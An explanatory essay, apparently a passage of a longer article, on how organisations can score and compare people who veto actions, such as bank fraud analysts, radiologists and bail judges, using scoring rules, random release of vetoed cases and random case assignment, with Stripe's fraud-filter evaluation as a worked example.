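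For a fraud team, this would penalise the warnings the bank needs. Suppose the current forecast gives a payment a 3% risk of fraud, and the last analyst to bet has evidence that the risk is 50%. Announcing 50% stops the payment and cancels the bet, so the analyst earns nothing. Announcing 4.7% lets the payment through, and the analyst expects to gain about 0.016 points under the Brier score for slightly improving the forecast.

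Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes removing forecasters' incentive to steer decisions by making them compete, so that one gains what the other loses. If two analysts with the same evidence each receive their own Brier score minus the other's, the term *p*(1 − *p*) cancels, and neither gains by steering the bank towards predictable cases. But if only one analyst has seen the evidence of fraud, that analyst can beat the other's score only if the payment goes ahead, and so may play down the risk.

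### What theorems rule out

With the bonus of 0.045, the analyst makes the right decisions and has a reason to state honest probabilities for approved actions, but not for vetoed ones. An analyst who thinks a vetoed action has a 10% risk of causing harm can write 90%, and no outcome will contradict it. To estimate how many vetoes prevented harm, a manager most needs the probabilities for vetoed actions.

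No scoring formula will fix this if the bank always follows its threshold. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no score can be strictly proper when the forecast mechanically determines the decision maker's choice (recounted in Chen and Kash, *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, 2011). They also found scores that lead an expert to name the best action and describe its prospects honestly. Chen and Kash extended the analysis to other decision rules, including randomized ones, and to scores that depend on which action the decision maker takes.

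In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues proved that a decision market can be strictly proper if and only if every action always has some chance of being taken. To see why, suppose two experts disagree only about an action that the decision maker will certainly not take. Any given report will earn them the same score on average, so the same report is best for both, but it can't be honest for both because their beliefs differ. For a single expert, the 2014 paper allows exceptions, but they are too scattered to be of much practical use.

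In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a decision maker always follows the expert's recommendation, without randomizing, every proper score amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the result. The net-benefit score gives the analyst a fixed number of shares. With the corrected Brier score, an analyst who states a lower risk takes a larger stake. A harmful outcome scores one point worse than a harmless one if the analyst said 0%, and 0.9 points worse if the analyst said 4.8%.

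Buying shares reveals only how much the expert expects the action to be worth. This is enough to work out the probability of harm when an action is either harmless or harmful by a fixed amount. But if a bad payment might lose $100 or $100,000, the bank learns the average loss and can't give the analyst a strict incentive to reveal the chance of the larger loss.

Rewarding additional accuracy would favour predictable actions over good ones. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the best action has several equally likely outcomes, while a bad action always leads to the same bad outcome. If the best action has ten possible outcomes, a quadratic score gives an honest expert 0.1 for recommending it and 1 for recommending the bad action. The unadjusted Brier score favours a veto so strongly because a veto is as predictable as an action can be.

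They also show that no expert must be able to profit when the decision maker's project fails. The fraud market breaks this condition because the analyst who said 4.7% would profit from a theft.

### How random release restores honesty

Suppose the bank lets each vetoed action go ahead with a small probability *r*, and multiplies the Brier penalty by 1/*r* whenever it does. An analyst who believes the risk is *p* and states *q* expects a penalty of

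*r* × (1/*r*) × [(*p* − *q*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)] = (*p* − *q*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The *r* cancels, so the expected penalty is the same as for an approved action. The analyst can't avoid this penalty by calling an action dangerous, and so again does best by stating *q* = *p*. Approved actions need no lottery, because everyone already knows what would have happened after a veto.

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students who know which questions are likely to be graded will neglect the others. But if any question might be graded, and the assistant gives more weight to those less likely to be chosen, a student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had graded the whole exam.

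This method makes scores depend heavily on luck. If *r* is 2%, the bank multiplies the penalty by 50, so an analyst who honestly gives a payment a 70% chance of being harmful loses 24.5 points if the bank releases it and it proves harmless. If *r* is 0.1%, the loss is 490 points. Chen and colleagues prove that in a decision market, the organiser's worst possible loss grows without limit as the chance of some action approaches zero. Capping the penalty to spare analysts will again distort the probabilities they state, much as the two-point cap on the net-benefit score did.

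Analysts don't need to know *r* in advance. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, note that forecasters need only trust that every action has some chance of being taken. Analysts may doubt even this. If they believe the bank would never release a payment they rated at 99%, they have no reason to distinguish 99% from 80%. Chen and colleagues concede that a promise to risk undesirable actions may not be credible.

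York and colleagues found a way to avoid deliberate randomness when several people judge the same case. Their recommenders report at the same time, without seeing each other's answers, and the lender combines the reports. Someone who gives a borrower a low chance of repaying can't be sure that the others will agree, so the lender may still make the loan, and its outcome will test the estimate. This works only if no recommender can be certain of blocking a loan. It would therefore help a bank judge its analysts on doubtful payments, but much less on those that every analyst recognises as fraud.

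Even when overseers state honest probabilities, their scores aren't comparable if their caseloads differ in risk. If A honestly states the risk of each of the four piles, A's average Brier penalty over 1,000 actions is 0.0142. Someone who reads nothing and writes 0.5% on every action in B's safer caseload gets a much better average, 0.0050. Writing 2.5% on every action in A's caseload would give an average penalty of 0.0244. A manager can see the value of A's reading of the evidence only by comparing A with people who judge similar cases.

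### Removing the penalty for hard cases

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, study the general problem of forecasts that influence events. They imagine a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict, and so announces a terrible jam there. Drivers switch to Route B, which the forecaster can predict well, and nobody finds out that Route A would have been clear. They prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee honest forecasts unless the scorer knows something about how forecasts affect decisions.

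One of their solutions adds a small reward for accuracy to a score like the net-benefit score. It works if the best decision is always better than the alternative by some minimum amount. In A's caseload, the smallest margin is in the slightly-off pile, where approving is worth 0.37 points more than a veto. An accuracy reward that always stays below 0.37 points can't make the wrong decision worth more than the right one. We can therefore ask overseers about the whole range of possible losses, which Oesterheld and Conitzer's result otherwise rules out. But real cases can fall anywhere, including exactly at the threshold, so no accuracy reward is small enough to guarantee this for every case.

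Their other solution is to estimate the term *p*(1 − *p*) and subtract it from the Brier penalty, leaving only (*p* − *q*)². An honest analyst then loses nothing on average by approving an uncertain action, and so no longer has that reason to veto everything. Estimating the term requires at least two outcomes for each forecast. For example, a bank might ask the analyst for a single probability covering 100 similar payments, then compare it with the share that turned out harmful.

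This would reward analysts for getting the average right, whether or not they can tell which payments are riskier. If the batch were A's entire caseload and the bank saw every outcome, an analyst who wrote 2.5% for every payment without reading any of them would get the best possible score. If the bank vetoed the whole batch, there would be no outcomes to compare.

Boeken and colleagues assume that once the decision is fixed, the forecast does not change the outcome, and they acknowledge that this may be hard to justify in practice. A bank would violate this assumption if a colleague looked more closely at approved payments that the analyst had rated at 4% than at those rated at 1%.

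### Scoring against proxies and colleagues

A bank that isn't willing to release any blocked payments can score the analyst's probability for each one against a *proxy*, a substitute for the missing outcome. The proxy might be whether other victims later report the account that would have received the payment, or a colleague's independent judgment of the payment.

An analyst scored this way does best by stating the probability of the proxy, which can differ from the probability of harm. Suppose reports from other victims eventually flag 80% of the accounts behind harmful payments, and mistakenly flag 5% of those behind harmless ones. For an ordinary payment with a 0.2% risk of harm, the chance of a flag is about 5.2%. An analyst who states that figure puts an ordinary payment above the 4.8% threshold. The bank can convert the figure back into a probability of harm if it knows both error rates,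 but to measure them it needs some cases where it knows whether the payment was harmful.

The analyst may also be able to influence the proxy. If a colleague reads the analyst's explanation before judging the case, a persuasive explanation improves the analyst's score even if it is wrong. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) argues that advice may influence the decision but must not determine the answer it is scored against.

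Della Penna also calculates how much an adviser can influence the proxy without making a lie more profitable than honesty. Let γ be how much more the adviser earns by honesty than by the best lie when the adviser can't influence the proxy. Let *D* be the adviser's private interest in the decision, *L* the most the payment can change with the proxy, and ε the most the adviser's report can shift the proxy's probabilities. Honesty remains the best policy if γ > *D* + 2*L*ε. If payments range from 0 to 1 and the report can shift a colleague's verdict by five percentage points, the condition becomes γ > *D* + 0.1. Half of that 0.1 covers manipulation of the verdict, and half covers telling a biased judge what the judge wants to hear.

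Higher pay can outweigh a private interest but not influence over the proxy, because γ and *L* grow together. A bank would do better to hide the analyst's explanation from the colleague, or to have someone who hasn't seen it settle a random share of cases.

Other schemes reward people when their reports fit those of their peers, without checking the reports against the truth. York and colleagues describe a field study by Hussam and others that used one such method to pay people for judging their neighbours' creditworthiness, which partly offset the incentive to lie for relatives. These methods can work when people have independent evidence about the same thing, but they are open to collusion, and analysts trained on the same rulebook will share its mistakes. If they all veto every payment to a foreign account, their reports will fit one another perfectly even when the vetoes are wrong.

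## Comparing overseers who receive cases at random

A bank can learn much more from the outcomes it already has if it assigns incoming payments to its analysts at random, in equal numbers. Each analyst should then receive about the same number of harmful payments. The bank can compare the analysts even though it still doesn't know that number.

Suppose two analysts, C and D, each receive 1,000 payments in this way and veto 60 of them. C misses five harmful payments and D misses 15. If each received *x* harmful payments, C prevented *x* − 5 harms and D prevented *x* − 15, so C prevented ten more than D whatever *x* is. C also made ten fewer false vetoes, because both vetoed 60 payments and ten more of C's were harmful. With the same benefit of 1 and loss of 20 as before, C was worth 210 more to the bank, which is also the difference between their net-benefit scores of 835 and 625. A bank that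 assigns cases at random can therefore use the score to rank analysts as well as to pay them.

Each analyst's record also limits how we can interpret the other's. D missed 15 harmful payments, so *x* is at least 15. C missed five and vetoed 60, so *x* is at most 65.

| Harmful payments each received | Harms C prevented | Harms D prevented | C's catch rate | D's catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 0 | 67% | 0% |
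| 25 | 20 | 10 | 80% | 40% |
| 65 | 60 | 50 | 92% | 77% |

C's record alone is consistent with any catch rate from 0% to 92%. Comparing it with D's mistakes raises the lower limit to 67%, because C presumably received as many harmful payments as D did and let only five through.

### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

The largest study of this kind, *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019), examined how radiologists look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. A radiologist who reports pneumonia is like an overseer who vetoes, because the patient gets antibiotics and afterwards it is often impossible to tell whether she had the disease. A patient whose pneumonia is missed will probably get worse and come back, so the researchers counted a miss whenever a patient sent away without a diagnosis received one within the next ten days.

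The study analysed 4.66 million X-rays, read by 3,199 radiologists, from an initial set of 5.5 million. The X-rays came from emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. The hospitals usually gave an X-ray to whichever radiologist was on call, so patients who arrived at the same place at similar times were assigned to radiologists almost at random.

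Which radiologist a patient got mattered a good deal. Moving from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise a patient's chance of being diagnosed with pneumonia from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of going home with undiagnosed pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%.

If radiologists differed only in how cautious they were, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. Suppose two radiologists rank the same 1,000 X-rays in the same order, by how likely each is to show pneumonia, and one diagnoses pneumonia in 20 more patients than the other. Anywhere from none to all of those 20 patients have it, so the more cautious radiologist misses 0 to 20 fewer cases. But Chan and colleagues found that for each extra percentage point in a radiologist's diagnosis rate, the miss rate was about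 0.29 percentage points higher. A difference in caution alone can't produce that, so some radiologists must have been worse than others at reading X-rays.

The same pattern could have appeared if sicker patients tended to go to the radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia most often. To check, the researchers predicted each patient's chance of a missed pneumonia from age, medical history, vital signs and other records. Across all hospitals, the patients of high-diagnosing radiologists had a slightly higher predicted risk. In the 44 of 104 local hospital groups where radiologists had patients of similar ages, the predicted risk hardly differed. The slope in those groups was 0.34, a little steeper than in the full sample, so sicker patients are a poor explanation for the pattern.

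The finding also undermines the *judges design*, a popular way of using random assignment that economists named after its early use in courts. Suppose a strict analyst vetoes 160 payments and misses eight harmful ones, while a lenient colleague vetoes 60 and misses 15. An economist using this design would infer that the 100 extra vetoes prevented seven harms, and so that payments on which the two would differ carry a 7% risk. This works if the strict analyst vetoes everything the lenient one would veto, plus 100 more. If the two rank payments differently, each will veto some that the other would approve, and the 7% doesn't describe any actual group of payments. Applied to the radiologists, the method would wrongly imply that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to come back with it.

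Some researchers rely on a weaker condition, *average monotonicity*. Roughly, it allows individual exceptions as long as stricter judges are, on average, more likely to detain any given defendant. According to *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, even this condition fails when signs that a defendant is dangerous are as clear as signs that a defendant is harmless, and judges start with no strong presumption either way.

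### How much is skill and how much is threshold

The slope shows that radiologists differ in skill, but not by how much. Chan and colleagues had to make further assumptions to estimate the size of the differences. In their model, each radiologist sees the patient's true condition imperfectly, with errors that follow a bell curve, and diagnoses pneumonia when the signs are strong enough. Skill is the correlation between what the radiologist sees and the true condition. It averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th.

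The average radiologist behaved as if missing a case of pneumonia were 6.7 times as bad as diagnosing it in a healthy patient. By the threshold formula, that means diagnosing it whenever its probability is above 13%. Radiologists' thresholds were fairly similar, from about 11% to 15% between the same percentiles.

The researchers then used the model to remove one source of variation at a time. Giving all radiologists the same skill reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Having them all weigh missed cases against false diagnoses in the same way reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on miss rates. So both skill and threshold affect how often a radiologist diagnoses pneumonia, but how many cases they miss depends mostly on skill. Unlike the upward slope, these percentages depend on the bell-curve assumption.

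More skilled radiologists tended to be older and to spend more of their time on chest X-rays. They also wrote shorter reports and took longer over them. A hospital that rewarded speed or long reports would, on average, have favoured less skilled radiologists.

### Why equal veto rates are a bad target

A less skilled overseer often ought to veto more than a skilled one, even when random assignment has given them similar cases. A manager who sees one analyst veto 6% of payments and another veto 20% may therefore be wrong to push them toward the same rate.

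Overseer A from the earlier example sorts 1,000 actions into four piles and vetoes the 60 that carry more than 4.8% risk. Overseer E receives the same mix, with 25 harmful actions, but can sort it into only two piles. E finds 200 actions suspicious, and 18 of them (9%) are harmful. The other 800 look fine to E, but seven of them (0.9%) are harmful. With the same 4.8% threshold, E should veto all 200 suspicious actions. E then vetoes more actions than A and also misses more harmful ones, like the less skilled radiologists. The table gives each overseer's gain over approving everything, if both use their evidence as well as they can.

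| Policy | A's gain | E's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each vetoes above 4.8% risk (A vetoes 60, E vetoes 200) | 360 | 178 | 538 |
| Both veto 60 | 360 | 53 | 413 |
| Both veto 130 | 334 | 116 | 450 |
| Both veto 200 | 285 | 178 | 463 |

Any common veto rate gives worse results than letting A and E set their own. If E may veto only 60 actions, E has to choose them from 200 that look equally suspicious, and will let through about 20 harmful actions instead of seven. If A has to veto 200, A must block ordinary actions to reach that number. A common rate also hides the problem, because A and E will look alike on the only measure the manager is watching.

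An overseer with no skill should approve every case in a caseload as safe as this one, so low skill doesn't always justify more vetoes.

Chan and colleagues used their model to compare a policy of equal diagnosis rates with other policies. In the table, 0% is present practice and 100% would mean no missed cases and no needless diagnoses. A missed case counts 6.7 times as much as a needless diagnosis.

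| Policy | Missed cases per 100 patients with pneumonia | Needless diagnoses per 100 patients with pneumonia | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | 19.4 | 126.8 | 0% |
| Same diagnosis rate for everyone | 20.0 | 123.2 | −0.2% |
| Best rate for each radiologist's skill | 19.2 | 127.1 | 0.4% |
| Raise the least skilled quarter to the 25th percentile | 17.5 | 123.9 | 5.9% |
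| Raise the less skilled half to the median | 15.3 | 116.9 | 14.4% |
| Combine two radiologists' readings | 10.8 | 94.7 | 34.8% |

The estimated loss from equal rates is much smaller than its margin of error, so we can't conclude that equal rates would have hurt veterans. But they would have brought almost no benefit, and a hospital that spent a year enforcing them could have spent that year on training. The figure for paired readings is an upper limit because it assumes that two radiologists make independent mistakes, and colleagues in the same hospital may make some of the same ones.

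The first row also shows that the radiologists together caught about 81% of pneumonia cases, and that about 39% of their pneumonia diagnoses were correct. Neither figure could be calculated from a single radiologist's own record. The low precision is reasonable given how much worse they considered a missed case than a false alarm.

### Selective labels and contraction

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the problem of selectively labelled data to what medical statisticians call *verification bias*. Begg and Greenes analysed this bias in 1983, long before computer scientists introduced the term "selective labels". Suppose a hospital wants to know how well a scan detects cancer, but doctors order biopsies mainly for patients whose scan suggests cancer. Cancers that the scan missed will seldom be biopsied, so the scan will seem to miss fewer than it does. Adjusting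 for the scan result may not be enough, since doctors also order biopsies based on other things they notice in the patient.

Machine learning researchers faced this problem when they asked whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than a judge. The algorithm would release some defendants whom the judge had jailed, and nobody knew what those defendants would have done if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposed a method called *contraction*, which avoids guessing the missing outcomes by starting from the most lenient decision-makers.

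Suppose the bank's most lenient analyst, L, received 1,000 payments at random, vetoed only 20, and approved 980, of which 22 proved harmful. The bank wants to know how a computer program that scores payments by risk would do with 60 vetoes. It takes the 980 payments L approved, sets aside the 40 that the program scores as riskiest, and counts the harmful ones among the remaining 940, whose outcomes are all known because L approved them. If ten are harmful, then L's 20 vetoes and the program's 40 together do better than D, who missed 15 with the same number of vetoes, and worse than C, who missed five.

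Contraction can test only rules that are stricter than the most lenient overseer. If L vetoed 20 payments, the bank can't learn from L's record what would happen with only 10 vetoes. The test also keeps all 20 of L's vetoes, even if the program would have approved some of those payments. If L is good at spotting obvious thefts, the program gets credit for stopping them. This matters less when L vetoed fewer payments.

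Lenient overseers also make it easier to judge everyone else. L missed 22 harmful payments and vetoed 20 others, any number of which may have been harmful, so L received between 22 and 42 harmful payments. If C and D received about as many harmful payments as L, C's catch rate is between 77% and 88%, and D's is between 32% and 64%. An analyst who approved everything would reveal the number of harmful payments they received exactly, at some cost to the bank. Chan and colleagues applied the same reasoning to groups of radiologists with different diagnosis rates. Without using their bell-curve model, they concluded that between 1.5% and 7.4% of the patients at risk had pneumonia.

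In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's. They estimated that using the algorithm's predictions could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities. According to Chan and colleagues, the study also found that when lenient judges released more defendants, crime rose by about as much as if they had picked the extra defendants at random. Judges who could rank defendants well by risk would have picked safer ones.

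### Judges who overrule an algorithm

In many courts, judges now make decisions after seeing an algorithm's recommendation, so a court needs to know whether judges improve on the recommendation when they reject it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied this using 37,855 cases handled by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city from 2016 to 2020. The city assigned judges by a rota, so defendants arrested at the same time were matched with judges largely by chance.

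A points system scored each defendant's risk from things like age and past arrests. It recommended release for about 84% of defendants and detention for the rest. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

A judge may override the algorithm because it is too strict or too lenient for them, or because they think the defendant's risk score is wrong. The researchers separated these reasons by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared how many of those defendants missed a court date or were arrested again with how many would have if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants as the algorithm did but preferred a different cut-off would do exactly as well as the algorithm.

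That comparison requires knowing what the misconduct rate would be if judges released everyone in the low-score group. The researchers estimated it from differences between judges. Some judges released nearly everyone in that group, and because cases were assigned almost at random, their defendants were similar to other judges' defendants. For each group of scores, the researchers plotted judges' misconduct rates against their release rates, fitted a line, and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

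By this measure, judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and that 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants. The 69% figure is the least certain, with a margin of error from about 41% to 97%.

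How could a judge do worse than a lottery? The estimated misconduct rate for all defendants, if the court had released everyone, was 14.7%. Among those whom judges actually released it was 15.9%. If both figures are right, the defendants in jail would have behaved better than the ones outside. Judges released 83% of defendants, so simple arithmetic puts the misconduct rate of the jailed group at about 9%. That is the judges' veto precision, and it is a shaky number, because the margin of error on the 14.7% allows anything from zero to about 20%. (Releasing everyone would lower the misconduct *rate*, but not the amount of misconduct, which would rise from about 13 to 15 cases per 100 defendants.)

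The researchers found no significant link between how well judges did and how often they overrode the algorithm, or their experience, sex, race or party. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Better and weaker judges also overrode the algorithm for similar-looking defendants, so the difference probably lay in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to become harsher after an unrelated defendant's arrest for a violent crime.

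The differences persist over time, so luck doesn't explain them. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and used the earlier half to predict how the judge's misconduct rate would compare with the algorithm's. Judges predicted to be one point worse than the algorithm were, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the later half.

The bail study covers one city and one rather simple algorithm, so it can't settle whether people should overrule machines. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on courts and found mixed results from comparisons of human and algorithmic predictions, and little evidence on when overriding an algorithm improves a decision. But the bail study does show that a court can measure overrides by their results, and that the court would have learned very little from counting them.

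### When the comparison fails

These comparisons depend on random assignment. If the bank sends its most confusing payments to D because D is its best analyst, D may miss more than C while doing better work. Angelova and colleagues compared judges within the same kind of shift, since the people arrested on a Saturday night differ from those arrested on a Tuesday morning. An auditor should also check that facts recorded before the assignment, such as the size of each payment, are similar across analysts, though this check can't detect a difference that nobody recorded. Without random assignment, and allowing for every possible behaviour of the jailed defendants, the bail study could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. With random assignment, the share was at least 87%, even when the researchers extended their lines only as far as the most lenient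 judge and assumed the best or worst about every defendant beyond that point.

Analysts who know that the bank ranks them may undo the random assignment by passing difficult payments to colleagues. Ranking also gives C less reason to tell D about a new kind of forged invoice, since D's misses make C look good. The bank would weaken this incentive to withhold information by paying each analyst for their own score and using the comparison mainly to decide who needs training.

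Even when cases are assigned at random, luck can greatly affect how overseers compare unless each has many cases. If two equally good analysts miss 20 harmful payments between them, the split will be at least as uneven as 15 to five about 4% of the time. A team of 20 such analysts contains 190 pairs, so about eight pairs would differ this much by luck. The judges in the bail study had about 600 cases each, yet the researchers say their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify how well a particular judge performs. They could tell that about one judge in ten beat the algorithm, but not reliably which ones. The problem is worse when harms are rare. If one payment in 100,000 is harmful, two analysts who review 1,000 each will almost certainly receive no harmful payments, so neither will miss any even if they approve every payment unread.

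Missed harms also have to be discovered, and at the same rate for every overseer. If the bank discovers only half of them, C and D will appear to have missed about three and eight instead of five and 15, which narrows the gap but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking could change if one overseer's customers check their statements more often than the other's. Radiologists' patients could have gone to a hospital outside the veterans' system, where the researchers wouldn't see them, so Chan and colleagues repeated the analysis on patients who relied heavily on the veterans' system. They also allowed for patients who caught pneumonia after the X-ray, whom no radiologist could have diagnosed. The main results held after both checks.

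The outcome measured must cover what the overseer is there to prevent. If a bank counts only thefts, an analyst's stops on payments to sanctioned companies will look like wasted vetoes. Bail was a good subject in this respect because the law told these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. Even when each kind of misconduct was weighted by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. A judge deciding a sentence may have several aims, and someone using the same method could mistake a different aim for poor judgement. Fear of blame is less of a problem. Albright's Kentucky study suggests that some judges jail more people to protect themselves, but comparing at equal release rates removes this effect unless the fear also changes which people they choose to jail.

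### Cases that every overseer vetoes

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) considers an algorithm that makes decisions about two groups of people when some of their outcomes are missing. Even without assuming anything about why they are missing, an auditor can sometimes prove that the algorithm is needlessly bad. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, the paper shows how to construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

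To calculate the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness, they also assume that outcomes are *missing at random*. This means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, those whose outcomes are missing are no more or less risky than the rest. They study algorithms, and the assumption would be self-defeating for judging human overseers. A good analyst stops a payment because of something that isn't in the record, such as a customer who seems to be reading answers from a script. Assuming that a veto carries no information beyond the record rules out this skill, but the bank wanted to find out whether the analyst has it.

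Comparing overseers also works only where they disagree. If every analyst vetoes all payments to a certain country, the bank has no record of an approved one, so assigning payments to analysts at random won't reveal whether any would have been harmful. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests that where experts decide consistently, and there is reason to think this comes from expertise, a computer model can learn from their shared decision in place of the missing outcome. This is sensible for a payment to an account that police have already linked to fraud, but if the analysts merely share a mistaken rule, the model will learn to treat that rule as correct.

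The bank could instead pay to uncover some of the missing outcomes, but it would have to choose which ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives a method for organisations that worry most about their largest losses. It calculates the range of severe losses consistent with the outcomes already visible, and how much revealing each further outcome would narrow that range. An organisation with a limited budget should start with the outcomes that narrow the range most for their cost. Revealing the outcome of a payment that resembles hundreds of approved ones will usually narrow it little. A kind of payment the bank has never approved could narrow it much more, though it may also be the most expensive to let through.

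## Letting a random sample of vetoed actions go ahead

Letting a random sample of blocked payments go ahead gives an analyst a reason to state probabilities honestly, and it can also show a bank roughly how many of its vetoes prevented harm, because the released payments will on average resemble the rest. The drawback is that the bank lets through payments it believes to be thefts. Stripe, which processes online payments for other businesses, has publicly explained how it did this.

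### How Stripe tested its fraud filter

Stripe's fraud software, Radar, gives each payment a risk score. Michael Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (2018), describes training a model on past payments and then blocking everything that scored above 50. A year later, a new model trained the same way on newer payments did much worse in tests. The old model had been blocking fraud for a year, so the blocked frauds were missing from the data that the new model learned from. Thieves also adapt, but Manapat says that this didn't explain so large a drop. Leela Senthil Nathan, in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another talk about Stripe's system, warns that models trained on such data would "forget" how to detect the blocked kinds of fraud. A bank that trained new analysts only on approved payments would have the same problem.

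Stripe's first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments that scored above 50. Manapat illustrates the calculation with invented figures for a million payments.

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Payments allowed | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Frauds among those allowed | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Estimated frauds among all payments | 10,000 | 80,000 |

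Each released payment stands for 20, so 4,000 frauds among them imply about 80,000 in the whole group. Blocking above 50 therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%, and veto precision is 80%. Without the release, Stripe would have known only that it had missed 10,000 frauds, so the catch rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 91%.

The filter would stop 89% of fraud if Stripe applied it without exceptions. During the test, Stripe let 4,000 of those 80,000 frauds through, so the filter stopped 76,000, or 84%.

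### Releasing more of the doubtful payments

Stripe then changed which payments it released. A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so the company loses money and learns little by letting it through. Manapat recommends releasing many payments just above the cutoff, fewer at 60, fewer still at 80, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at 100. He suggests thinking of this as a budget of $10,000 a month for deliberate fraud losses, to be spent mostly on payments the company is least sure about.

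A plain count of the allowed payments would now include too few with high scores. To correct for this, Stripe counts each allowed payment as 1/*r* payments, where *r* is the chance it had of being allowed. A payment with a 20% chance counts as five if it is allowed and as zero if it isn't, so on average it counts as one.

| Score | Chance of going through | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | Legitimate |
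| 45 | 100% | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | Legitimate |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Fraud |

The payments above 50 have a total weight of nine, of which five is fraud, so veto precision is 5/9, or 56%. All the fraud has a total weight of six, so the catch rate is 5/6, or 83%. The same four payments can also be used to estimate how other cutoffs would have done. Blocking above 40 would catch all the fraud with a precision of 60%, and blocking above 62 would catch 83% of it with a precision of 100%. Four payments are too few for reliable estimates, but a company with millions can test as many new rules as it likes without releasing any more payments.

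Large weights can make estimates unstable. If Stripe releases one in 10,000 of the payments that score 100, each released payment counts as 10,000. Manapat says the company's charts of precision and catch rate over the past 90 days jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

Thieves also retry blocked payments. If each attempt has a 5% chance of release, a thief who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through. Manapat advises releasing or blocking each checkout session as a whole, because repeated attempts by one person aren't independent evidence.

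### When the blocker is a person

Stripe judged a model by letting a random sample of the payments it vetoed go ahead. A model gives the same payment the same score every time, so the company can test a new cutoff on old payments. An analyst can't judge a payment a second time without being influenced by the first judgment, so the bank can test other cutoffs only if the analyst wrote down a probability with each decision.

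The test can also change how people behave. An analyst who sees a vetoed payment going through may phone the customer to stop it, and one who knows that the bank reverses some vetoes by lottery may take less care over them. The bank's software should draw the lottery after the analyst's decision is final, and hide the result from the analyst and from colleagues who review payments later until the outcome is known. If those colleagues check a released payment more closely than an ordinary approved one, its outcome no longer shows what would have happened if the analyst had approved it.

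The biggest difference is the number of payments. Manapat's example has 5,000 released payments, enough to estimate the 80% precision to within about one percentage point. Overseers A and B each vetoed only 60 payments in a year, so releasing a sample of those would give a much less accurate estimate.

### Releasing six of A's vetoes

Suppose the bank releases six of A's 60 vetoed payments at random. Twenty of the 60 were harmful, so on average two of the six will be. The bank loses 40 on those two and gains four from the others, a net loss of 36, which is a tenth of the 360 that A contributes. Any six of B's vetoed payments would be harmless, so releasing them would earn the bank six.

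Each released payment counts as ten. A's two harmful payments and four harmless ones therefore suggest that A's vetoes were worth 10 × (40 − 4), or 360, while B's six harmless payments suggest a loss of 60. The net-benefit score, which was 835 for both analysts, did not show this difference. But A's sample will often contain more or fewer than two harmful payments.

| Harmful payments among A's six | Chance | Estimated worth of A's vetoes | Plausible number of harmful payments among all 60 |
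|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | −60 | 0 to 26 |
| 1 | 26% | 150 | 1 to 37 |
| 2 | 35% | 360 | 4 to 45 |
| 3 | 22% | 570 | 8 to 52 |
| 4 or more | 9% | 780 or more | At least 15 |

There is an 8% chance that A's sample contains no harmful payments and A looks exactly like B. The last column uses the usual 95% standard. Even with the most likely result, two harmful payments out of six, it is plausible that anywhere from four to 45 of the 60 vetoed payments were harmful. That is enough to show that A's vetoes were worth making, since they cover their cost if at least three of the 60 were harmful. But it is very weak evidence of how good A is, so a bank that based bonuses on one year's sample would mostly be rewarding luck.

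Releasing 12 payments instead of six would cut the chance of finding nothing to 0.4% and would cost 72. The bank could also combine results over several years, provided A doesn't change much, or pool the results of a whole team to judge how the team is doing.

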